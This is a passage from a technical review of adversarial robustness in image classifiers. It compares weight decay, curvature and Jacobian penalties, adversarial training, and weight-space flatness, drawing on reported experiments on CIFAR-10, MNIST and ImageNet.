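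To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradient at x and the gradient a short distance away in the FGSM direction. It needs two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a 20-step PGD attack. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

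| Network and accuracy | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Penalising curvature thus recovered most of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, but fell 4 to 7 points short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings could explain the gap. They checked for gradient masking with 100-step PGD and a gradient-free attack, and neither reduced robust accuracy by much. AutoAttack, which came later, has lowered the figures for many defences of that period.

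Yang and colleagues got less favourable results with a different penalty on departures from local linearity. Their network kept clean accuracy at 91.4%, but its robust accuracy was only 22.1%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. Low curvature does not help if the slope stays steep, and this network was more than three times as sensitive near the test images as the adversarially trained one.

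These findings qualify the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function is vulnerable if its slope is large in the dual norm. Adversarial training makes the loss around the data more linear and less steep.

### The attack as a search for the most sensitive direction

A network with ten classes has ten scores, so its sensitivity at a point is a matrix. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every score with respect to every input coordinate. Within one linear region of a ReLU network,

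f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ

exactly. The largest L2 change in the scores under an L2 budget of ε is therefore ε times the largest singular value of J.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, showed that PGD finds this value by the power method. This method computes the largest singular value of a matrix J by multiplying a vector by J, then by its transpose Jᵀ, rescaling, and repeating until the vector's direction stops changing. In each PGD step, the forward pass applies J, the backward pass applies Jᵀ, and the projection rescales the result.

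Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of J, the greatest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. The input and output norms may each be L1, L2 or L∞. The equivalence requires all perturbations within the budget to stay in one linear region, PGD to take extremely large steps before projecting, and the attack to maximise the distance between the clean and attacked scores. Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. But the researchers found that after adversarial training the network stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the training budget, so the result still holds approximately.

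It also gives a reason gradient penalties fall short against multi-step attacks. With two classes and one score, J has a single row, and the gradient already points in the most sensitive direction. With ten scores, computing the gradient amounts to one step of the power method, which is generally not enough to find the most sensitive direction.

### Distance to the boundary and weakly predictive features

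Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted slices through input space around test images. After adversarial training, the decision boundary was flatter and farther from the images. To move the boundary away from the data, a network may have to stop using some features that help on clean inputs.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₁ equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

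With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An L∞ adversary with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to −0.03y, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature, x₁, barely changes, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

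L∞ adversarial training gives the weak features no weight in this case, because each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the correct class's score by 0.03 on average, while the attack lowers it by 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier.

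### Changes in the convolution filters

A convolutional network detects local patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 robust models from RobustBench, covering 13 architectures and about 616 million 3 × 3 filters. They compared these with models of the same architectures without robust training.

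The filters in the robust models were more varied. In the standard models, a single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among filters, compared with 39% in the robust models. The robust models also had fewer filters with all weights near zero, and their groups of filters overlapped less. The differences were largest in the first layer and the deepest layers.

Almost all the robust models had many first-layer filters that compute a weighted sum of the colour channels at one pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such a filter, followed by ReLU, acts as a threshold, so a perturbation that leaves the sum below zero has no effect on the unit's output. In plots of one network's activations, perturbations disappeared from parts of the image.

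The comparison does not isolate adversarial training, because some of the robust models used extra training data, while the standard models that Gavrikov and Keuper trained themselves did not. The differences shrank on harder datasets. Their measure of how far the filter patterns had shifted fell from 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust, and the comparison excluded their first layers because those use larger filters.

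### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Robust networks usually classify clean images less accurately than standard ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop in accuracy for 186 models listed on RobustBench. The table includes only the models for which Bunzel found the clean accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean change in clean accuracy, percentage points |
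|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 |

The standard accuracies come from other training runs with different recipes, so adversarial training alone does not explain the differences. Extra training data may also have made the drop in accuracy look smaller for some robust models.

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss may be unavoidable. For their data, they proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e when the budget is at least 2η. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%, and at 96% it cannot exceed 76%. The limit arises from inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 while their weak features indicate −1. In clean data, such an input usually belongs to class −1 and has a misleading strong feature. Under attack,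 it usually belongs to class +1, and the adversary has shifted its weak features. The classifier has to give both the same label, and the attacked examples are 19 times as common. More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every possible classifier.

Yang and colleagues replied that real images differ from the constructed data, in which the classes overlap. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. The classes in three other image datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

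If every two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any perturbation smaller than r. For two classes, one can use

f(x) = (distance from x to class −1 − distance from x to class +1) / 2r

On an input of class +1, the first distance is at least 2r and the second is zero, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r and the score by less than 1, so the label stays the same.

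This proves that such a classifier exists, but a learner would need to know every possible image of each class to build it. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even if a perfect classifier exists, trained networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training makes those features unusable. The disagreement is partly about what "unavoidable" means, because Yang and colleagues consider the best possible classifier, while the losses in the table are for classifiers that people can train with the available data.

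The training results suggest that generalisation is a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images.

They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss is the clean loss plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and attacked inputs. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy (*SORA*, 2026). With a weight of 6, dropout raised TRADES's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to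 63.2%. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robust accuracy.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the amount of training data limits how well robust classifiers generalise. A result from Tsipras and colleagues seems to conflict with this view. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they used few training images, especially on MNIST, but as they added images the advantage shrank and then became a loss. More data also helps standard training, and may help it to use weak features that adversarial training rules out.

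Recent work has not settled whether robustness must come at the expense of accuracy. *FrameShield* (2025), which applies adversarial training to detecting unusual events in video, calls the tradeoff inherent to the method. In its tests, TRADES slightly improved clean accuracy but noticeably reduced robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still attributes the tradeoff to predictive but fragile features. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical doubts that the tradeoff is unavoidable, and aims to improve accuracy and robustness together.

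Some of the loss also depends on how training uses the budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for networks trained on a random mixture of budgets that includes clean images. A ResNet-18 reached 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Giving clean images more weight raised these figures to 92.8% and 44.9%. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.3% to 46.6%. So clean and robust accuracy do not always move in opposite directions, even with one method and one dataset.

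### A local penalty and a global one

The gap between training and test robustness is a weakness of any local penalty. Roth and colleagues point out that a limit on the weights bounds sensitivity at every input, including test images. The disadvantage of such a global limit is that it also restricts steepness where there are no data.

The earlier example, with class −1 at x = 0 and class +1 at x = 1, shows the difference. The function with the smallest weights rises steadily from −1 to 1 between the two points, with a slope of 2 and a penalty of 2. Another function stays at −1 until x = 0.4, climbs to 1 at x = 0.6 and stays there, with a maximum slope of 10 and a penalty of 20. Both functions put the boundary at x = 0.5, so they withstand the same attacks. At ε = 0.3, however, the attack reduces the first function's scores from 1 to 0.4 in magnitude, for a logistic loss of 0.51, while the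 second function's scores stay at 1, for a loss of 0.31. Adversarial training therefore favours the second function, even though weight decay favours the first and the second has a Lipschitz constant five times as large.

Roth and colleagues compared a global and a local penalty in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The global penalty was the sum of the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices, a close relative of the L2 penalty. The local penalty was the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image. They set the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network. The local penalty and adversarial training both strongly reduced the Jacobian's singular values at test images and made the networks equally robust. The global penalty had almost no effect on the singular values and added little robustness.

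They also changed inputs slightly and counted how many ReLU units kept the same on/off state. Adversarial training made the linear regions much larger around test images but had no effect on their size around random points in the input space.

The global penalty may have failed partly because these networks used batch normalisation, which breaks the link between weight size and sensitivity. The local penalty acts on the function itself, so normalisation does not weaken it in this way.

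The two methods also differ in how they treat many small weights. In the example with 10,000 weak features, suppose a linear classifier needs an average score of 1 on the correct side. Using only the strong feature takes a weight of 1.11, with a squared L2 norm of 1.23 and an L1 norm of 1.11. Using only the weak features takes 10,000 weights of 0.0033 each, with a squared L2 norm of 0.11 and an L1 norm of 33. Weight decay therefore penalises the weak features about eleven times less than the strong one, while L∞ adversarial training penalises them about thirty times more. Very strong weight decay leads to the nearest-centroid direction, which here gives 99.9% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 0.06. Adversarial training at the same ε relies on the strong feature and reaches 95% clean and robust accuracy.

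## The loss as a function of the weights: flatness and sharpness

A network's loss depends on both its weights and its input. With the weights fixed, the loss is a surface over inputs, and its slope and curvature near the data largely determine how easily an attack succeeds. With the data fixed, the loss is a surface over weights, which training descends. An attack can move each input in its own worst direction, whereas a change to the weights affects the loss on every example at once. Weight decay changes the route training takes across the weight surface, while adversarial training changes the surface itself by replacing the loss on each example with the loss under attack.

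### Sharpness and the rescaling problem

Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a solution. It may matter for generalisation because test data produce a slightly different loss surface from training data, with the lowest point at different weights. This shift has little effect on the test loss in a flat region, but can raise it a lot in a narrow valley.

One measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, which is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most. Another is the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius r around the weights:

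max [L(w + v) − L(w)], where ‖v‖₂ ≤ r

At a minimum, for small r, this rise is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

Both measures can change when the function does not. Take the earlier model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it on a single point with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The largest eigenvalue at such a solution is a² + b², so it depends on how the two layers share the work:

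| Measure of sharpness | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise within a ball of radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Largest rise when each weight changes by at most 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The last row shows the remedy, which is to limit each layer's change to a fixed fraction ξ of that layer's norm. The ball then scales with the weights, so rescaling has no effect.

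The problem also arises in real networks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled the convolutional layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Batch normalisation follows each of these layers, so the network's predictions stayed essentially the same. Halving the weights raised the largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505. Robust accuracy was 37.2% in all three cases.

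Weight decay can therefore raise or lower this measure. In the two-weight model, it penalises a² + b², which is the largest eigenvalue. In a normalised layer, smaller weights make the eigenvalue larger unless the function also changes.

### Weight decay and training stability

An L2 penalty of (λ′/2)‖w‖₂² adds λ′ to every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. This direct effect is trivial, since it is the same for every network and usually tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue. Weight decay has a meaningful effect on sharpness only if it leads training to weights where the loss on the data is sharper or flatter.

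The learning rate α limits how sharp the loss can be before gradient descent becomes unstable. In a direction with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − αS. If S exceeds 2/α, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/α and then oscillates around that level while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. If weight decay only added λ′ to the curvature, the sharpness of the data loss would settle at 2/α − λ′.

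Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* by training small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the training images at every step. Stronger weight decay slowed the growth of sharpness in every architecture they tried, so training took longer to reach the edge of stability.

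After that point, the effect depended on the architecture. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached about 2/α, but weight decay damped the oscillations. In a fully connected network with 200 hidden units, the level at which sharpness settled barely changed until λ′ passed a critical value, then fell. With α = 0.02 and λ′ = 0.02, sharpness settled at about 80, below the simple prediction of 99.98. Six runs from different random starting weights gave consistent results.

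Saether and colleagues explain the lower level by comparing two effects on the sharpness S. A step along the data gradient changes S by about −α∇L·∇S, which is positive while training is sharpening the surface. The decay in the same step changes it by about −αλ′ w·∇S, which is negative if S falls when all the weights shrink. Apart from a small correction, sharpness stops rising once

λ′ w·∇S > −∇L·∇S

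In the fully connected network with strong decay, this happened before sharpness reached 2/α, but in the convolutional networks it did not happen during the sharpening phase at any decay strength tested. The paper leaves the reason for this difference to future work.

Even after sharpness had settled at this lower level, near 80, individual steps often raised the loss while it fell overall, as at the ordinary edge of stability. A sharpness below 2/α is therefore not enough to show that training is stable.

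These results also do not show that weight decay makes a network less sensitive to its input. Saether and colleagues found that stronger decay reduced how far the outputs can move when the weights change, but they did not test adversarial changes to the inputs. They also measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, so part of the drop in sharpness may reflect smaller weights rather than a different function. Their theory does not yet cover training on small batches, which is how most networks are trained.

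### A rougher surface under adversarial training

As the weights change, the worst perturbation for an example can switch abruptly. The adversarial loss is continuous at the switch, but its slope can jump.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with a single weight w, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(w)). If the input can change by up to ε, the worst input is 1 + ε when w is positive and 1 − ε when w is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps by ε at w = 0, from ½(1 − ε) on the left to ½(1 + ε) on the right. At ε = 0.6 it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and at ε = 1.2 from −0.1 to 1.1. In the second case the slope changes sign, so the minimum is at w = 0, where the classifier ignores its input.

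Deep networks can have such jumps anywhere that two perturbations are equally damaging. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂, Liu and colleagues proved that the gradients of the adversarial loss differ by at most

A‖w₁ − w₂‖ + 2εB

where A limits how fast the gradient of the clean loss changes with the weights, and B limits how fast it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not. Stochastic gradient descent therefore has no guarantee of reaching a point where the gradient is zero. Under their assumptions, the chance that the gradient is still larger than 4εB after long training is below one third.

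These results are upper limits, so they allow for large gradients but don't show that such gradients occur. The evidence comes from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger budgets made it harder for training to move the weights away from their starting region, kept gradients large late in training, and led to sharper minima, as measured by the Hessian. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the budget gradually at the start of training and then varied it in cycles. This gave higher robust accuracy than a fixed budget without extra computation, and the result depended less on the learning rate.

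*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) makes a similar claim for linear classifiers. One reason to expect this is that an attack can move a correctly classified point off the flat part of the logistic loss. Lowering the score from 7 to 3.5 makes the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score about 30 times larger.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs

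If a sharp weight surface harms robustness on test images, training could flatten it directly. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed a way to do this called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It minimises the worst adversarial loss in a small region around the weights. For each batch, the training program takes these steps:

1. It attacks the inputs with PGD, using the current weights w.
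2. It finds a change v to the weights that raises the average loss on the attacked inputs. The change to each layer may be at most a fraction ξ of that layer's norm.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights w + v.
4. It removes v and applies the gradient step to the original weights w.

The second step chooses one v for the whole batch, whereas PGD chooses a separate perturbation for each image. A single gradient step was enough to find v, and the method added about 8% to training time.

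Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without AWP and tested both versions with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point during training and at the end.

| Dataset | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | Final, without AWP | Final, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |

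The gains also held under AutoAttack, though they were smaller for ordinary adversarial training. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 85.6%. Combined with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2% and clean accuracy from 84.7% to 85.4%.

Most of the improvement in the table is in the final networks, because AWP reduces robust overfitting (the late fall in test robust accuracy) more than it raises the peak. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes the gain mainly to reducing robust overfitting. In its experiments, small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it significantly. The paper suggests this is because the network has to use some of its capacity to withstand changes to its weights.

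Wu and colleagues also found that raising ξ to 0.02 made the surface flatter than smaller values did, but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. They also tried random weight perturbations, which had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the surface as much as AWP did with ξ = 0.005. Perturbations of that size made the network so hard to train that its robust accuracy dropped. So flattening the surface helps only if the network can still fit the attacked training images.

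### Flatness and robust generalisation

Stutz and colleagues compared flatness and robustness across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They measured the robust loss, meaning the loss on attacked test images, and how much it rose when they perturbed the weights. For average-case flatness, they took the mean rise over ten random perturbations of up to half of each layer's norm. For worst-case flatness, they searched for the most damaging weights and inputs together, with weight changes of well under 1%. In both cases they computed new attacks on the inputs for the perturbed network, since attacks made for the original weights would understate the loss.

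Networks with a flatter robust loss generally had a lower robust loss. The correlation was 0.85 for average-case flatness and 0.54 for worst-case flatness, but only 0.27 for average-case flatness measured on clean images. Within a single training run, the loss surface became sharper as robust overfitting set in, so stopping early also gave a flatter solution.

The loss surface was also flatter with stronger weight decay. *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, by Stutz and colleagues, reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at several decay coefficients. A smaller rise in the loss means a flatter surface. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255.

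| Weight decay | Average rise in robust loss | Final robust accuracy, training images | Final robust accuracy, test images | Test robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 87.3% | 34.3% | 39.7% |
| 0.001 | 1.30 | 86.7% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| 0.005 | 1.20 | 76.1% | 40.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 76.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 67.2% | 41.9% | 45.2% |

Adding a little weight decay improved test robustness by about five percentage points, with or without early stopping. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 made the final loss surface more than twice as flat but did not make the early-stopped networks more robust. The differences among those networks are small enough to be chance, because each figure comes from only 1,000 images. Raising the coefficient above its smallest value mainly limited the decline in robustness late in training, as AWP did.

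This evidence is correlational. Strong weight decay, extra data and aggressive image augmentation all keep a network from overfitting its attacked training images, and this could improve both flatness and robustness without one causing the other. AWP comes closer to an experiment because it targets flatness directly, but it also changes how well the network fits the training data.

Some of the correlation may also come from confidence. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score without changing any decision. For an attacked image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, this roughly doubles both the loss and the amount by which a given relative weight change raises it. The rescaled network therefore appears sharper and, if robustness is measured by loss, less robust, although its robust accuracy is the same. Stutz and colleagues observed that reducing the robust loss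 has little effect on robust accuracy while the loss is above 2.3, which is the loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses at random.

There were exceptions to the link between flatness and robustness. Training with batches of 8 images instead of 128 raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 41.8%, although the surface was sharper by both measures. When Stutz and colleagues capped the size of individual weights, tighter caps improved robustness and worst-case flatness but made average-case flatness worse. They concluded that a robust network needs at least one kind of flatness.

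The results of Stutz and colleagues do not contradict the finding of Liu and colleagues that larger budgets lead to sharper minima, because Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with different budgets, while Stutz and colleagues mostly compared different ways of training with the same budget. The Hessian comparison also depends on the scale of the weights.

### Robustness to weight faults

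A network can resist changes to its inputs and still be sensitive to changes in its weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated a hardware fault that sets randomly chosen weights to zero. They used a network with three convolutional layers, trained on MNIST with and without adversarial examples at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

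Without faults, the adversarially trained network had 98.4% clean accuracy and 91.2% accuracy under PGD. As the number of faults grew, its clean accuracy began to fall earlier than the normally trained network's, and the gap widened noticeably once more than 20% of the weights were zero. With 40% at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% on clean images and 60.5% under PGD, and with 80% at zero its accuracy was close to chance.

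These faults are large perturbations. Zeroing a random quarter of a layer's weights changes the layer's weight vector by about half its norm, the largest random change that Stutz and colleagues allowed. The result is therefore weak evidence about sharpness very close to a solution.

Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to a position that is more sensitive to changes in the weights, but they did not test this. They averaged over only five runs, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy at 40% faults was 31 percentage points, so they treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size. The adversarially trained networks also received five extra epochs of training, which could have contributed to the difference. In earlier work they cite, adversarial training also made fully connected networks more vulnerable to weight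 perturbations.

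## Experiments that compare the two methods

Most experiments so far varied either weight decay or adversarial training, but not both. A few older papers compared weight penalties with adversarial training directly, mostly in small models, and reached conflicting conclusions. Other researchers have since tested how well adversarial training protects against perturbations outside its threat model, but have rarely done the same for weight decay.

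### Weight penalties in small digit classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early comparison on MNIST using maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An L1 weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 proved too large, while smaller coefficients let the network train successfully but gave no regularisation benefit.

Adversarial training worked much better. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the losses on clean images and on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. This lowered the clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84% in a network with 240 units per layer, and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs in one with 1,600. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

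They also trained networks on random noise of the same size. The FGSM error was still 86.2% when the noise randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. Random noise is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so it rarely gives the network a harder example. The benefit of adversarial training therefore came from the direction of the perturbations.

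These results provide little evidence on how well weight decay works as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the L1 norm of one layer's weights and gave no error rate under attack for the networks trained with this penalty. They also measured robustness only with FGSM, a weak test for a deep network.

Tanay and Griffin tested L2 weight decay on its own. They trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits for 50 epochs. The settings differed only in the decay coefficient, which was 0.0001 for one copy and 0.1 for the other. Test error was 1.6% with weak decay and 1.2% with strong decay. With strong decay, the training and test errors were almost equal and the filters were smoother.

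Tanay and Griffin then took one random image of each digit and changed it until the network recognised it as the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. Each attack continued until the new label had a median probability of 0.95. Because strong decay shrinks a network's scores, this target could have been harder to reach even if the decision boundary had been just as close. They corrected for this by setting each network's softmax temperature so that its median confidence on test images was 0.95. The network with strong decay still needed perturbations with larger L2 norms, and these perturbations made more sense to a human observer.

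This is better evidence that weight decay can move the boundary away from the data, but it comes from only ten images and includes no adversarially trained network. Tanay and Griffin saw a weaker effect in deeper models, and left open whether better control of the scores could overcome this or whether the non-linearity of those models is a fundamental obstacle.

### A linear classifier for 3s and 7s

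Galloway and colleagues argued that weight decay is the better of the two methods. They began with the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to tell 3s from 7s, and compared several ways of making it robust:

| Classifier | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7 as weights | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same starting weights, then training with L2 coefficient 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
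| Random starting weights, L2 coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random starting weights, L1 coefficient 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 coefficient 32 | not given | 25% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Almost all of the 40-point drop in FGSM error, from 99% to 59%, came from the starting weights. These point along the line between the class centroids, the direction that very strong weight decay favours in a linear classifier. Further training with a mild L2 penalty lowered the error by only about one point. Weight decay can also reduce the error without these starting weights, since a strong L2 penalty reached 64% from random ones.

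FGSM training had about half the error of the L2 classifiers under this attack. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier, so no other L∞ attack of the same size would raise these error rates. The L1 penalty also did better than the L2 penalty, as expected, because the L1 norm is dual to the L∞ norm. With a coefficient of 32, it did slightly better than FGSM training. This can happen because FGSM training minimises the logistic loss under attack, not the number of errors.

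The ranking changed when Galloway and colleagues used a different attack, which set a small number of chosen pixels to 1, the maximum brightness. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. The classifier trained without any defence withstood this attack, and the one trained with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

The way the weights are spread over the pixels can explain the reversal. Suppose two classifiers give similar scores on ordinary images. One has 400 weights of size 0.01 and the other has 20 weights of size 0.15:

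| | 400 weights of 0.01 | 20 weights of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Score change, all pixels moved by 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Score change, 20 pixels moved by 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Training on L∞ attacks favours the 20 large weights over the 400 small ones because the large weights have a smaller L1 norm. Weight decay favours the small weights, with which an attacker gains little by changing any single pixel.

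However, the pixel test was harder on some classifiers than on others, because Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels from the largest positive and negative weights of the FGSM-trained classifier and of one with a strong L1 penalty. An attacker who chose pixels from the L2 classifier's own weights would probably have done more damage to it.

### A small and a large network on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network with about 185,000 parameters. They trained one copy with weight decay (an L2 coefficient of 0.001) and another without it. They compared both with the adversarially trained Wide ResNet published by Mądry and colleagues, which has 32 layers and about 250 times as many parameters.

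Both small networks were also trained adversarially, first on clean images for 50 epochs and then on seven-step PGD examples with ε = 8/255 for another 200. The experiment therefore shows what weight decay adds to adversarial training, but cannot show whether weight decay could replace it.

The two small networks differ only in weight decay, so they give the cleanest comparison. Under 20-step PGD with budgets below 16/255, the network with decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate, and the largest gap was 6.8 points at ε = 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without decay did better, but by then accuracy had fallen to about 15%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Weight decay could shrink these networks' scores because they had no batch normalisation, so the gain might not occur in networks with normalised layers.

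The small network with weight decay was less accurate than the large network under L∞ attacks with small budgets, and overtook it only above about ε = 40/255. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the small network was already close to chance at less than half that budget. The attack also took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move each colour value by at most 40/255 from its random starting point. At larger budgets it might not reach the edge of the permitted range, so the measured accuracy may overstate the robustness of either network.

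The small network had a clearer lead when Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen colour values within each image. It became more accurate than the adversarially trained large network once they had swapped about 11% of the values. With 26% swapped, it classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained network and 15.4% for a large network with standard training.

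Weight decay probably explains only part of this gap. The small network with decay beat the one without it at every level of swapping, but the benefit was greatest below 20% and between 40% and 90%, and 26% falls outside both ranges. Random swapping is also a form of noise, since it does not search for the most damaging changes.

Galloway and colleagues did search for damaging changes with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack. This attack uses the derivatives of the scores to choose pairs of colour values, sets them to the maximum and repeats until the network gives a chosen wrong label or the attack reaches its limit. For each image, they tried all nine wrong labels:

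| Limit on changed values | Images | Attack success, small network with decay | Attack success, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 2% | 10 | 52% | 58% |
| 3% | 10 | 69% | 81% |
| 4% | 10 | 81% | 86% |
| 5% | 10 | 88% | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 26.9% | 28.4% |

The small network did better in every row, but ten images are too few for a reliable comparison. When Galloway and colleagues repeated the 1% test with 100 images, the difference shrank from 13 points to 1.5.

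Their last test used fooling images, which look like noise to a person but which the network confidently classifies. Starting from random noise, they took one FGSM step towards each of the ten classes. Against the small network with decay, the success rate peaked at around ε = 20/255 and then fell almost exponentially. Against the large network, it rose and then levelled off. The large network's prediction margin was more than twice as wide as the small network's at every ε.

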